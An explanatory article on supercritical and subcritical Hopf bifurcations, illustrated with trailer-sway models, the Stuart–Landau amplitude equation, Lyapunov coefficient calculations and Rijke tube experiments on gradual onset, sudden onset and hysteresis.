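# Supercritical and subcritical Hopf bifurcations: gradual onset, sudden onset and hysteresis

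## What a Hopf bifurcation is

A Hopf bifurcation is the point at which a steady system, as some condition changes, starts to oscillate without an outside rhythm driving it. Examples include a trailer that starts to sway above a certain speed, a heated tube that starts to sound, an aircraft wing that starts to flutter, and a nerve fibre that starts to fire repeatedly under a steady current. There are two types. In the supercritical type, the oscillation grows smoothly from zero and disappears at the same point when the change is reversed. In the subcritical type, it can jump to a large size and persist well after the condition has returned below the point of onset. The difference matters in practice because it affects whether removing a cause also removes its effect. For the same reason, the two types offer a comparison for abrupt changes in language models, although those changes are not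 oscillations.

### A trailer that begins to sway

In *Controlling the nonlinear dynamics of trailer sway*, Vizi, Vörös and colleagues (2026) recorded sway on a real vehicle on a closed test track. At high speed, the sway began without any provocation. At other speeds, the vehicle ran straight and stable, but the driver could start the sway with a quick jerk of the steering wheel. The team then modelled a 2,400 kg vehicle towing a 985 kg trailer, and their model illustrates all the basic concepts of Hopf bifurcations.

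The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines what it will do next. For the swaying trailer, these are the angle at the hitch and three velocities that describe how the vehicle and trailer slide and turn. The control parameter is the condition that someone changes slowly from outside, here the driving speed. The investigator chooses which condition to vary. Horvath and Takacs (2021), in *Stability and local bifurcation analyses of two-wheeled trailers considering the nonlinear coupling*, also worked out what happens as the load sits higher or further forward.

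An equilibrium is a state the system stays in if nothing disturbs it. The trailer is in equilibrium when it runs straight, even though it is moving, because all four numbers are zero and remain zero. An equilibrium is stable if small disturbances die out. In the model of Vizi and colleagues, straight running is stable up to a critical speed of about 34.1 metres per second, or 123 km/h. Above that speed, even the slightest disturbance grows.

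The trailer's swing grows until it reaches a fixed size, then repeats at that size as long as the speed stays the same. Such an isolated, self-sustained oscillation is called a limit cycle. Its amplitude depends on the system and not on the push that started it, whereas a frictionless pendulum swings more widely after a harder push.

The basin of attraction of a stable state is the set of starting states from which the system settles into it. At low speed, every starting state is in the basin of straight running, so no jerk of the wheel can cause a lasting sway. In a range of speeds just below the critical one, there are two basins, and a large enough jerk moves the trailer from the basin of straight running into the basin of the sway. The driver on the test track had found that a large jerk could cause a lasting sway. That result is hard to explain without a second basin, since a system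 with a single stable state would have returned to it. The model reproduces the sway amplitudes from the track well, but its frequencies are somewhat off.

### What happens to small disturbances

Close to an equilibrium the equations become simple. The forces on a slightly disturbed trailer are very nearly proportional to the disturbance, and equations of that kind have solutions that grow or shrink exponentially, often while oscillating. The rates are the eigenvalues of a matrix, the Jacobian, which collects the factors of proportion. Where two eigenvalues form a complex pair α ± iω (i being the imaginary unit), small disturbances behave in time t as

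exp((α ± iω)t)

In this pair, ω determines how long one full swing takes, which is 2π/ω, and α determines how fast the swings grow or shrink. For a sway with one swing per second, each swing is about 39 per cent smaller than the one before if α is −0.5 per second, and about 65 per cent larger if α is +0.5. The Hopf point is the value of the control parameter at which α passes from negative to positive while ω is not zero.

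Horvath and Takacs computed that, for a realistic trailer, the pair of eigenvalues that determines stability crosses the imaginary axis at 29.9 metres per second, about 108 km/h. Oscillations decay below that speed and grow above it. At the boundary of stability, their frequency is between 0.8 and 1.3 swings per second.

The condition on ω excludes the case where a single real eigenvalue passes through zero. In that case the system leaves its equilibrium without oscillating, typically for another steady state. Vizi and colleagues also found a boundary of this kind when they added automatic steering to their model, and they distinguished it from the boundary at which sway begins. In *Commentary*, an essay on Hopf's original paper, Golubitsky and Rabinowitz give two more conditions that the exact theorem requires. α must pass through zero at a nonzero rate, and no other eigenvalue may have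 a real part of zero at that moment.

The linear approximation predicts unlimited exponential growth, so it can't determine how large the oscillation becomes. That depends on the nonlinear terms it leaves out, which are negligible for tiny disturbances but matter more as the oscillation grows. The sign of the first Lyapunov coefficient determines whether these terms limit the growth or amplify it.

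### Gradual onset and sudden onset

In a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, the neglected nonlinear terms hold the growth back. Just beyond the Hopf point, the equilibrium is unstable, but a small stable limit cycle surrounds it, and the system settles onto that cycle.

```
amplitude
  |
  |                                     ========
  |                              =======
  |                          ====
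  |                        ==
  |                       =
  |=======================H . . . . . . . . . .
  +--------------------------------------------> control parameter

  =  stable     .  unstable     H  Hopf point
```

If the control parameter rises slowly from a value to the left of H, the amplitude stays at zero up to H and then climbs along the curve. If the parameter falls again, the amplitude follows the same curve back to zero at H and stays there. Each parameter value has one amplitude, whether the parameter is rising or falling.

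A gradual onset is still steep at first. Near the Hopf point, the amplitude of the limit cycle grows with the square root of the parameter's distance from that point, a rule that Bertram's lecture notes *Bifurcations* give for both types. The curve of amplitude against the parameter therefore leaves the axis vertically, and at a quarter of a given distance the oscillation already has half the amplitude it has at the full distance. Someone who raises the parameter in coarse steps could easily mistake this for a jump.

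If the neglected terms strengthen the growth, the small limit cycle is unstable and exists at parameter values where the equilibrium is still stable. Beyond the Hopf point, the system has no small stable limit cycle to settle onto. The prefixes "super" and "sub" indicate whether the small cycle lies above or below the critical parameter value.

```
amplitude
  |                            ==================
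  |               =============
  |          =====
  |         F
  |          . .
  |              . . .
  |                    . .
  |                        .
  |=========================H . . . . . . . . . .
  +--------------------------------------------> control parameter

  =  stable     .  unstable     H  Hopf point     F  fold point
```

An unstable limit cycle is an oscillation that the system could in principle sustain but never does in practice, because the smallest deviation drives the system away from it. Oscillations that start inside the cycle shrink to rest, and those that start outside it grow towards the large swing. The cycle lies on the border between the two basins of attraction. Vizi and colleagues point out that, for the trailer, the unstable cycle determines how hard a push must be to start the sway.

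As the control parameter rises towards H, this threshold falls. The equilibrium remains locally stable, but its basin of attraction narrows until, at H, the unstable cycle shrinks onto it. The system then jumps to the large oscillation, which already existed below H. Real systems usually jump a little earlier, because close to H a small disturbance is enough. Horvath and Takacs list wind gusts and uneven roads among the disturbances that set off a sway.

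When the parameter falls back below H, the equilibrium becomes stable again, but the system stays on the large limit cycle, which is also stable, until the parameter reaches F. At F, the fold point, the stable and unstable limit cycles meet and vanish, and the oscillation collapses. (Bertram uses the technical name, a saddle-node of periodics.) Between F and H the system has two stable states at the same parameter value, which is called bistability. As a result, the system switches to the large oscillation at H when the parameter rises, and back to the equilibrium at F when it falls. This difference between the two switching values is called hysteresis.

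After the sudden change, a system of the kind in the second diagram returns to rest only once the parameter has gone below F. How far the parameter must move to get there depends on the system, and if F lies outside the reachable range, the change is irreversible for practical purposes. Writers on the subject sometimes call the change irreversible in general. The lecture notes *MAM2046W* state that it can't be reversed, then add, more accurately, that such vibrations are very hard to get rid of without a large change in the parameters.

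The local theory of the Hopf point covers only a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. It establishes that the small cycle is unstable, but does not guarantee a fold. Finding where the system goes after it leaves this neighbourhood requires an analysis of the whole system. For the trailer, Vizi and colleagues followed the unstable cycle numerically away from the Hopf point until it folded back and became the stable sway.

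The trailer model of Horvath and Takacs shows that the type of Hopf bifurcation does not determine the amount of hysteresis. With the centre of gravity a metre above the axle, onset is subcritical, but the bistable range of speeds is so narrow that they doubt it has any practical relevance. With some lower loads, onset is supercritical, yet there is a range below the critical speed in which a large push starts a lasting sway. The small stable cycle still appears gradually at the Hopf point, but the curve of cycles folds further along, so that a large stable oscillation also exists below the critical speed.

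They also found that when they blocked the trailer's pitching in the model, onset at the same high load became supercritical, while the critical speed stayed the same. Engineers commonly leave pitching out because it doesn't affect small disturbances, but it does affect the terms that determine the type of bifurcation. A model without pitching can therefore predict the correct critical speed but the wrong type of onset.

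Both diagrams assume that the control parameter changes slowly enough for the system to settle at each value. When a driver brakes hard, the speed changes too quickly for this. On the test track, the sway at first grew when the driver slowed down. Vizi and colleagues simulated slowing the vehicle by 10 metres per second over different lengths of time. When this took two or three seconds, the angle at the hitch increased rapidly even after the vehicle had reached speeds at which only straight running is stable. When it took ten seconds, the trailer spent longer at the dangerous speeds and the sway lasted longer. Five seconds seemed a good compromise.

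Their other remedy is to change the thresholds rather than the speed, using automatic steering that works against the turning of the vehicle. If the controller reacts quickly, this raises the Hopf point and moves the bistable range to higher speeds. With a long delay, the critical speed can end up lower than with no controller. In a simulation at 35 metres per second, just above the uncontrolled Hopf point, the steering ended the sway without braking. It had to stay on, because straight running is unstable at that speed without it and the sway would have started again.

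### History and names

The idea of a bifurcation goes back to Henri Poincaré, who studied how the possible motions of a system change with its parameters. In the Soviet Union in the 1930s, Aleksandr Andronov and Evgenia Leontovich worked out the ways a limit cycle can appear in systems with two state variables, according to *Introduction to Part II*, which opens the second volume of a treatise by a Nizhny Novgorod research group. Andronov had published his results on the onset and stability of oscillations in such systems by 1937 in *Theory of Oscillations*, written with Vitt and Khaikin, although the first edition omitted Vitt's name.

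Eberhard Hopf published his theorem in 1942, for systems with any finite number of state variables. "I scarcely think that there is anything new in the above theorem", he wrote, and credited the methods to Poincaré. Golubitsky and Rabinowitz, who quote the remark, do not know what led him to the problem, and Hopf could not recall when someone asked him many years later. They suspect that it came from fluids, because his paper mentions the regular shedding of vortices behind an obstacle in a fast enough flow. Because Hopf was not the theorem's only originator, many authors write "Andronov–Hopf bifurcation", and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hopf bifurcation* gives both names.

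Physicists and engineers also use the older terms soft excitation, where the oscillation starts from zero, and hard excitation, where it needs a push or arrives at full size. The related terms "safe" and "dangerous" come from N. N. Bautin, whose 1949 monograph used them to classify the boundaries of stability. *Introduction to Part II* explains that a system crossing a safe boundary stays close to its old state, even though that state has become unstable, while a system crossing a dangerous boundary is thrown far from it. A supercritical Hopf point is therefore a safe boundary, and a subcritical one is dangerous. Bautin's terms also cover cases outside Hopf's theorem, where an equilibrium is lost without any oscillation. For example, the boundary is dangerous when a stable equilibrium meets an unstable one and vanishes.

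## The equation that separates gradual from sudden onset

One short equation can produce both gradual and sudden onset, and its thresholds are simple enough to find with a pocket calculator. It describes an oscillation by its amplitude r and its phase θ, an angle that measures how far the current cycle has progressed.

```
dr/dt = μr + ar³ − r⁵
dθ/dt = ω
```

The phase advances at the constant rate ω. The equation for r does not contain θ, so the amplitude changes in the same way whatever the phase. The equilibrium is r = 0, and every positive r at which dr/dt is zero is a limit cycle.

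### What each term does

The coefficient μ in the linear term μr is the growth rate of small disturbances (the real part of the eigenvalues), so the Hopf point is at μ = 0. In a real system, μ depends on the control parameter, such as the trailer's speed, and near the Hopf point it is nearly proportional to the parameter's distance from that point. Textbooks therefore treat μ itself as the control parameter.

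The cubic term ar³ slows the growth if a is negative and speeds it up if a is positive. It has little effect on small oscillations. With μ = 0.04 and a = −1, it is only 0.25% of the size of the linear term at r = 0.01, but the two cancel at r = 0.2. The sign of a is the sign of the first Lyapunov coefficient, so it determines whether the bifurcation is supercritical (negative) or subcritical (positive).

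The term −r⁵ limits growth, but its effect is significant only at larger amplitudes. If a is positive, the equation needs a term that eventually stops the growth, and −r⁵ is the simplest one. Its coefficient is −1 because we chose convenient units.

The equation has no r² or r⁴ term. A quadratic force pushes the oscillation outwards during one part of the swing and inwards during another, and to a first approximation the pushes cancel over a full swing. Kuznetsov proves this in *Elements of Applied Bifurcation Theory* with a change of coordinates that removes all the quadratic terms and all the cubic terms except one. Removing that last term would require dividing by twice the growth rate, which is zero at the Hopf point. Any two-variable system that meets the conditions of Hopf's theorem, and in which a is not zero, therefore behaves near its Hopf point like dr/dt = μr + r³ or dr/dt = μr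 − r³.

Physicists call this the Stuart–Landau equation. Lev Landau proposed an equation of this form in 1944 to explain how turbulence begins, and John Trevor Stuart tried to derive it from the equations of fluid motion in 1958. Fluid dynamicists usually write the cubic term with a minus sign in front, so their Landau constant is positive in the supercritical case, whereas a is negative.

The equation for θ is also simplified. In most real oscillators the frequency shifts slightly as the amplitude grows. Kartofelev (2024), in *Lecture notes #7 Nonlinear Dynamics YFX1560*, includes a term br² for this shift, then drops it as small. The term does not affect the amplitude.

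### Gradual onset, with a = −1

If a is −1, the cubic term limits the growth by itself and the fifth-order term can go:

```
dr/dt = μr − r³ = r(μ − r²)
```

For negative μ the right-hand side is negative at every amplitude, so all oscillations die out. For positive μ it is zero at r = √μ. This is the square-root rule, which gives an amplitude of 0.1 at μ = 0.01 and 0.2 at μ = 0.04.

This limit cycle is stable. At μ = 0.04, an oscillation with r = 0.1 grows at a rate of 0.003 and one with r = 0.3 shrinks at a rate of 0.015, so both approach r = 0.2. If μ then falls back to 0.01, the amplitude falls back to 0.1.

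At the Hopf point, μ = 0 and only the −r³ term remains. The equilibrium still attracts, but weakly. An oscillation takes 150 units of time to shrink from 0.1 to 0.05 and another 600 to halve again, whereas under exponential decay every halving would take equally long. In the subcritical case the cubic term has the opposite sign, and the equilibrium already repels at μ = 0. Kuznetsov notes that the type of a Hopf bifurcation depends on whether the equilibrium is stable at the critical value.

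He also warns that a gradual onset can look sharp if the parameter keeps changing. Suppose that μ rises steadily from −0.2 and that nothing disturbs the system after the start. The initial disturbance shrinks until μ reaches zero, then grows, regaining its original size only at μ = +0.2. By then the stable cycle has an amplitude of 0.45, and the oscillation seems to appear suddenly. A slower rise does not shorten the delay, because it gives the disturbance more time to shrink as well as more time to grow. In practice, noise shortens the delay by continually supplying new disturbances.

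### Sudden onset, with a = 1

With a = 1, the equation needs all three terms:

```
dr/dt = μr + r³ − r⁵ = r(μ + r² − r⁴)
```

A limit cycle exists where the bracket is zero. The bracket is a quadratic expression in r², so the usual formula gives

```
r² = (1 ± √(1 + 4μ)) / 2
```

The plus sign gives the large stable cycle, and the minus sign gives the unstable cycle, which exists only while μ is negative because r² would otherwise be zero or less. Both cycles require 1 + 4μ to be at least zero, so the fold point is at μ = −0.25.

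At μ = −0.1, the square root is 0.775, and the two cycles have amplitudes of about 0.336 and 0.942. A disturbance of 0.3 dies out, because dr/dt is −0.005 there. A disturbance of 0.4 grows, because dr/dt is +0.014, and it ends as an oscillation of 0.942. The same calculation at other values of μ gives the whole diagram:

| μ | Disturbance needed to start the oscillation | Amplitude of the large oscillation |
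|---|---|---|
| below −0.25 | no disturbance is enough | none |
| −0.25 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| −0.20 | 0.526 | 0.851 |
| −0.10 | 0.336 | 0.942 |
| −0.05 | 0.230 | 0.973 |
| −0.01 | 0.101 | 0.995 |
| 0 | any, however small | 1 |
| 0.10 | any, however small | 1.045 |

Suppose μ rises slowly from −0.4 in a system with very little noise. The amplitude stays near zero until μ = 0 and then jumps to 1. If μ now falls, the oscillation continues below μ = 0. Its amplitude is still 0.94 at μ = −0.1 and 0.71 just before it collapses at μ = −0.25. The amplitude alone therefore gives little warning that the oscillation is about to stop.

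Reversing a change in μ may not return the system to equilibrium. If μ rises from −0.1 to 0.05 and then returns to −0.1, a system that started at equilibrium keeps oscillating, because its amplitude of 0.942 lies outside the equilibrium's basin of attraction. To stop the oscillation, one can either lower μ below −0.25 or keep μ at −0.1 and push the system until its amplitude is less than 0.336, after which it comes to rest by itself.

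Just below the fold, the two cycles no longer exist, but the amplitude still falls very slowly around r = 0.7 on its way to rest. Kartofelev calls this region by its common name, a "ghost". At a small distance δ below the fold point, the amplitude takes roughly π/√δ units of time to pass through it. With ω = 1, that is about 5 swings if δ is 0.01, and about 50 if δ is 0.0001. An oscillation that persists for a while below the fold point therefore does not prove that a stable cycle still exists there.

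The final amplitude of the system jumps at μ = 0, but growth toward it can be very slow at first. Exactly at the Hopf point, a disturbance of 0.1 takes about 50 units of time to grow to 0.5, and then fewer than 3 more to reach 0.9. A disturbance of 0.01 takes about 5,000 units to grow to 0.5.

### A visible jump with almost no hysteresis

Sudden onset and hysteresis come from the same term, but they do not shrink together. For any positive a, the cycles satisfy

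```
r² = (a ± √(a² + 4μ)) / 2
```

At μ = 0 the large cycle has r² = a, so the amplitude jumps from 0 to √a. The fold is at μ = −a²/4, where the square root in the formula for r² is zero.

| a | Height of the jump | Width of the hysteresis in μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.0625 |
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.000025 |

When a falls from 1 to 0.1, the jump in amplitude shrinks to about a third and the width of the hysteresis range to a hundredth. An experimenter who can set μ only to the nearest 0.005 would see the system with a = 0.1 start abruptly at an amplitude of 0.316 and stop at what looks like the same setting, even though the onset is subcritical. The trailer with the high load in the model of Horvath and Takacs is probably an example.

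The system also evolves more slowly when a is small. Rescaling the amplitude by √a, μ by a² and time by 1/a² turns the equation into the case a = 1, so a system with a = 0.1 goes through the same stages as one with a = 1 but takes a hundred times as long. An experimenter who doesn't wait long enough at each value of μ may therefore find a difference between the upward and downward sweeps that is caused by the short wait rather than by bistability.

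In a real system, the braking term has a coefficient e that need not be 1. The height of the jump is then √(a/e) and the width of the hysteresis range is a²/(4e), so both are larger when e is small.

### The borderline between the types

At a = 0 the cubic term vanishes and only the quintic term limits the growth. The amplitude is then the fourth root of μ, which is 0.1 at μ = 0.0001 and 0.316 at μ = 0.01. The onset is continuous and has no hysteresis, but it is much steeper than at a = −1, where the amplitude at μ = 0.01 is about 0.1.

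To reach this borderline, one normally has to adjust a second condition besides the control parameter. The result is a map with μ on one axis and a on the other:

```
                          a
                F  both   H
                    F     H
  rest only           F   H    oscillation only
                        F H
                         FH
--------------------------B----------------------> μ
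                          H
  rest only               H    oscillation only
                          H

  H  Hopf points     F  fold points     B  borderline, a = 0
```

The onset is gradual when the system crosses the lower half of the line H and sudden when it crosses the upper half. The bistable region is a wedge that starts at B and widens slowly, as a²/4. Mathematicians call B a Bautin point or generalized Hopf point.

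Changing a second condition can switch a real system between supercritical and subcritical onset. *Metamorphosis of transition between states of limit cycle oscillations in aeroacoustic system* (2026) cites an example from the Rijke tube, a tube that starts to sound when a heated mesh inside it gets enough power. The onset became subcritical at a higher flow rate through the tube.

Local theory normally can't guarantee a fold of limit cycles, but Kuznetsov explains that a calculation with the first and second Lyapunov coefficients establishes one for parameter values near the borderline, or Bautin point. The second coefficient, which corresponds to the fifth-order term, is laborious to compute. Even for two state variables, Kuznetsov's formula fills most of a page in a later lecture of the series *Bifurcation Phenomena*.

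When a is small, the equation is a good approximation to any system of this kind because the large cycle has a small amplitude. At a = 1 the cycle is far from the equilibrium, where a real system would have further terms of comparable size. The figures for a = 1 (0.336, 0.942 and −0.25) are exact for the equation, but they only illustrate the pattern for a real system.

### How to calculate the sign of a

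For a system with two state variables x and y, the lecture summary *Hopf Bifurcations* gives a formula for a from a 1983 textbook by Guckenheimer and Holmes. It applies in coordinates where the equations at the Hopf point have the form

```
dx/dt = −ωy + f(x, y)
dy/dt =  ωx + g(x, y)
```

Here f and g contain all the nonlinear terms. Subscripts stand for partial derivatives at the equilibrium, so that f_xy means the derivative of f once with respect to x and once with respect to y. Then

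```
16a = f_xxx + f_xyy + g_xxy + g_yyy
      + (1/ω) [ f_xy(f_xx + f_yy) − g_xy(g_xx + g_yy)
                − f_xx g_xx + f_yy g_yy ]
```

In Kuznetsov's convention, the first Lyapunov coefficient is this a divided by ω. Rescaling the variables changes its size but not its sign, so its size is no use for comparing two systems.

Kuznetsov (2010), in *Bifurcation Phenomena*, works through an example with no cubic terms at all. With his two variables exchanged, to fit the form above, it reads

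```
dx/dt = −y + αx + x² + xy + y²
dy/dt =  x
```

The Hopf point is at α = 0, where ω = 1. The function g is zero, and the derivatives of f are f_xx = 2, f_xy = 1 and f_yy = 2. All the third derivatives are zero, so the formula reduces to 16a = 1 × (2 + 2) = 4. This gives a = 1/4, so the onset is subcritical. Kuznetsov gets the same value by a different method that uses complex numbers.

We can also use a to estimate the threshold just below the Hopf point. Small disturbances grow at the rate α/2 in this system, so the unstable cycle lies where α/2 + r²/4 = 0. At α = −0.02, r = 0.2, and a disturbance clearly larger than that will not die out.

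Replacing +xy with −xy changes f_xy to −1 and a to −1/4, so the onset becomes supercritical. The linear part does not change, and the eigenvalues are α/2 ± i√(1 − α²/4) in both versions. Someone who measured only small disturbances could not tell the two systems apart, because both have the same frequency, decay below the Hopf point and growth above it.

The Jacobian cannot distinguish gradual from sudden onset because it contains only first derivatives, whereas the formula contains second and third derivatives. Kuznetsov points out that without the nonlinear terms, the system has closed orbits of every size at the Hopf point and none at any other parameter value. In a diagram of amplitude against μ, these orbits form a vertical line at μ = 0. The nonlinear terms bend this line. If it bends towards positive μ, the onset is gradual, and if it bends towards negative μ, the onset is sudden.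 In both cases the line starts from the same point and in the same vertical direction.

Quadratic terms can decide the type of bifurcation indirectly, even though their direct effects cancel over a full swing. A quadratic force slightly shifts the centre of the oscillation and adds a component at twice the frequency. Both then act back on the oscillation through the quadratic terms, and their combined effect is proportional to r³. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives a formula for any number of state variables, with separate terms for the third derivatives, the shift of the centre and the component at double frequency.

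In systems with many variables, the shift can involve a variable that plays no part in the small oscillation. The trailer's pitching is probably such a variable. Because the trailer is symmetrical between left and right, a small sway does not make it pitch in proportion, but a larger sway makes it pitch a little, which changes the load on the tyres. That would explain why blocking the pitching in Horvath and Takacs's model changed the type of bifurcation but not the critical speed.

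In some models, the first Lyapunov coefficient has the same sign for every choice of constants. Kuznetsov calculates it for a model of predators and prey in which the control parameter is the amount of prey at which a predator hunts at half its maximum rate. As this amount falls, the predators become effective even when prey is scarce, and at a critical value the two populations begin to cycle. The coefficient is −rc²d²/ω, where r, c and d are positive constants for the growth of the prey, the hunting and the death of the predators. It is always negative, so the cycles in this model always start small. They appear as the parameter falls, and Kuznetsov calls the prefixes "super" and "sub" somewhat misleading because what counts as "after" the bifurcation depends on whether the parameter is rising or falling.

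### What the type leaves open

A positive a does not guarantee a large stable cycle. Without the fifth-order term, the equation with a = 1 has no such cycle, and at μ = 0 an oscillation with an initial amplitude of 0.1 becomes infinite after 50 units of time. A real amplitude can't become infinite, so either something breaks or a force missing from the model limits the growth.

According to Kartofelev, a system may end up after a subcritical Hopf bifurcation at another equilibrium, on a distant limit cycle, at infinity or, if it has three or more state variables, in chaotic motion. Whether it returns when the parameter change is reversed depends on the basin of attraction of that distant state.

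A gradual onset does not rule out jumps either, because terms of higher order can fold the curve of stable cycles further along. The simplest equation that shows this goes up to the seventh power:

```
dr/dt = μr − r³ + cr⁵ − r⁷
```

Here a is −1, and the onset at μ = 0 is supercritical for every value of c. With c = 1.9, there is hysteresis, but it lies entirely above the Hopf point. As μ increases, the amplitude grows smoothly from zero until μ = 0.161, where it jumps from 0.61 to 1.07. As μ decreases, the large oscillation lasts until μ = 0.090, where the amplitude drops from 0.95 to 0.34, then declines smoothly to zero.

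With c = 2.2, the jump comes at μ = 0.129 and the large oscillation lasts down to μ = −0.240. Between −0.240 and zero, the equilibrium is stable to small disturbances, but a large oscillation also exists. Some of the trailers with lower loads behaved this way. Someone who tested such a system only near the Hopf point would classify it as safe, but going slightly too far beyond that point would start an oscillation that persists even when μ is brought back well below it.

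These secondary jumps do occur in experiments, although *Mean-field synchronization model of turbulent thermoacoustic transitions* (2022) treats them as exceptional. *Rijke tube* (2022), a review of research on such tubes, cites measurements by Mukherjee and co-workers on a burner of this type, in which a small oscillation gave way to a large one at the same frequency.

Turbulence limits the equation more fundamentally, because a turbulent flow is never steady and so has no strict equilibrium from which an oscillation could grow. *Metamorphosis of transition between states of limit cycle oscillations in aeroacoustic system* argues that the classic picture, in which a second parameter turns a supercritical onset into a subcritical one, does not describe how onset changes in turbulent systems.

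### The same equation without an oscillation

Nothing in the equation for r refers to a rotation. If one drops the phase and replaces r by a quantity x that can also be negative, the result describes a system that moves from one steady state to another:

```
dx/dt = μx + ax³ − x⁵
```

This is a pitchfork bifurcation. The usual example is a thin ruler pressed from both ends. It stays straight under a small load and bows to the left or right under a larger one. Here x is the sideways deflection of the ruler's middle.

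This system never oscillates, but it shows gradual onset, sudden onset, bistability and hysteresis with the same numbers as the oscillating case. With a = −1 and no fifth-order term, two bowed states replace the straight state as μ rises through 0. They lie at x = ±0.2 when μ = 0.04, and the bow disappears when μ returns to zero. With a = 1, the system jumps at μ = 0 to a deflection of +1 or −1 and springs back only at μ = −0.25. At μ = −0.1, a sideways push of more than 0.336 moves it to 0.942.

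A pitchfork bifurcation needs a symmetry, such as that of a ruler that bends equally well to either side, because without it even powers of x can appear in the equation. A Hopf bifurcation doesn't need this symmetry. A swing with amplitude −r is the same as a swing with amplitude r half a turn later, so the rotation itself excludes even powers of r.

Real steady systems are rarely perfectly symmetrical, and a small constant bias h on the right-hand side of the equation represents this asymmetry. With a = −1, the bias removes the bifurcation, so the deflection increases smoothly through μ = 0 with no exact point of onset. With a = 1, a bias of h = 0.01 makes the jump towards the favoured side happen earlier, at about μ = −0.09 instead of 0, but moves the return from that side only from −0.25 to about −0.26.

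## A heated tube that shows both types

The horizontal Rijke tube is an air duct with an electrically heated wire mesh inside. As the heater power rises, the tube's tone can grow from almost nothing at low airflow, but at higher airflow it starts at nearly full strength.

### How heat keeps the tone going

In 1859 Rijke used a burner to heat a metal gauze in the lower half of an upright tube. According to the review *Rijke tube*, a loud sound began soon after he took the flame away and faded as the gauze cooled. The tube made no sound when the gauze was in the upper half or when the tube lay flat. Rijke concluded correctly that the sound needs a draught of air past the gauze, but he could not explain why the gauze had to be in the lower half.

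Lord Rayleigh found the general rule, now called Rayleigh's criterion. Heat that enters the air while a sound wave compresses it raises the pressure further and strengthens the wave, while heat that enters when the air is expanded weakens it. If p′ and q′ are the deviations of the pressure and the heat release from their averages, the tone grows when p′q′, averaged over a cycle and added up over the whole tube, exceeds the acoustic losses.

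This also explains the position of the gauze. In the tube's lowest tone, air moves in from both ends, compresses in the middle and moves out again, so the pressure peaks a quarter of a cycle after the inward motion is fastest. A hot wire gives off more heat when air passes it faster, but the heat transfer lags a little behind the air speed. In the half of the tube nearest the inlet, the inward motion has the same direction as the draught, so the wire gives off most heat slightly after the inward motion peaks. This delay brings the heat closer to the pressure peak, and the tone gains energy. In the other half, the inward motion opposes the draught, so the wire gives off most heat while the air is moving out, and the delay takes the heat further from the pressure peak.

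For a short delay, the gain is proportional to sin(2πx/L), where x is the distance from the inlet and L is the tube's length. It is greatest a quarter of the way along, where experimenters usually put the mesh, and zero in the middle and at the ends.

In Rijke's upright tube, rising hot air drove the flow, so adding heat also increased the airflow. In 2003, Matveev laid the tube on its side and drove the air through it mechanically, so an experimenter could set the heater power and the airflow separately.

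### Gradual and sudden onset in one tube

In *Change of criticality in a prototypical thermoacoustic system*, Etikyala and Sujith (2017) used a duct one metre long and 9.2 cm square, with the mesh 25 cm from the inlet. A compressor supplied the air through a large chamber that kept the compressor's noise out of the duct. In each run they varied the heater power, which was the control parameter, and kept the airflow constant. Between runs they changed the airflow from 105 down to 45 standard litres a minute, in steps of five (a standard litre is the amount of air that fills a litre at a fixed reference temperature and pressure). At 100 litres a minute, the air in such a duct moves at only about 20 cm per second.

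They preheated the tube for 20 minutes, then changed the power in small steps, waiting 120 seconds after each one for the temperature to become steady. They also checked the damping by briefly playing the tube's own tone through a loudspeaker, and went ahead only if the tone then died away at a rate within 5% of 18.5 per second. At that rate, the amplitude halves in about 0.04 seconds.

At 100 litres a minute, there was only background noise of 4 to 10 pascals until the heater power reached 614.3 W. A 155 Hz tone then appeared, and the sound pressure jumped by about 80 pascals, to more than 130 decibels. Raising the power further, up to 630 W, made the tone only slightly louder. When the power was reduced, the tone lasted until 573.1 W. The hysteresis was therefore 41.2 W wide, or 6.7% of the onset power.

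At 60 litres a minute, the tone began at 335.2 W, with a total sound pressure of about 7 pascals, 2 above the average background. The tone then grew with the square root of the distance from the onset. When the power fell, it followed the same curve down and stopped at 335.8 W. The two powers are practically the same, because each reading is uncertain by about 0.4 W.

The weakness of the tone at onset is better evidence of a supercritical bifurcation than the missing hysteresis. In the amplitude equation, the width of the hysteresis shrinks with the fourth power of the jump. If the jump at 60 litres had been 40 pascals instead of 80, the hysteresis would have been 16 times narrower than at 100 litres, about 0.4% or 1.4 W. With a jump of 27 pascals, it would have been about 0.3 W and lost in the measurement error, although nobody would have missed the jump. The tone that actually appeared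 had a pressure of about 5 pascals at most. (Independent sounds add by their squares, and 5² + 5² is about 7².)

In the runs at other airflows, onset was supercritical up to 65 litres a minute and subcritical from 70, where the hysteresis was still very narrow. Etikyala and Sujith plotted its width against the Strouhal number, which here is the time the air takes to pass a heater wire divided by the period of the tone. The Strouhal number falls as the air flows faster, from 0.36 at 60 litres a minute to 0.22 at 100. The width, as a fraction of the onset power, was proportional to the Strouhal number raised to −5.86, so an airflow 10% faster widens the hysteresis by about 75%.

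A power law never reaches zero, so this one cannot hold all the way to the change of type. At 60 litres it would give a hysteresis of about 1 W, but none was measured. Etikyala and Sujith's model therefore assumes that the cubic coefficient is proportional to the difference between a critical Strouhal number and the actual one, which makes the width fall to zero. They put the critical value at 0.36, but a change of type between 65 and 70 litres corresponds to about 0.31 to 0.34.

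The experiment does not establish their conclusion that the Strouhal number itself determines the type. They changed the Strouhal number only through the airflow, not through the wire thickness or duct length, so any other quantity that depends on the airflow could equally be responsible. They also chose the model's constants to match the measurements qualitatively rather than deriving them from the heat transfer at the mesh.

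### A similar tube with only sudden onset

Three years earlier, the same laboratory had obtained a different result from a nearly identical tube, with the mesh in the same place and the same damping. In *Influence of system parameters on the hysteresis characteristics*, Gopalakrishnan and Sujith (2014) varied the heater power at eight airflows from 1.25 to 2.34 grams a second (roughly 60 to 115 litres a minute) and found that onset was subcritical at every airflow.

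At the highest of these airflows, the tone started at 337 W and stopped at about 307 W. At the lowest, they saw a jump but no hysteresis when they changed the power in steps of 2 W. Repeating the run in 0.5 W steps revealed the hysteresis, and the same happened at the next three airflows. The narrowest hysteresis they measured was 0.6% of the onset power, with an uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points. They warn against calling an onset supercritical before testing it with fine enough steps.

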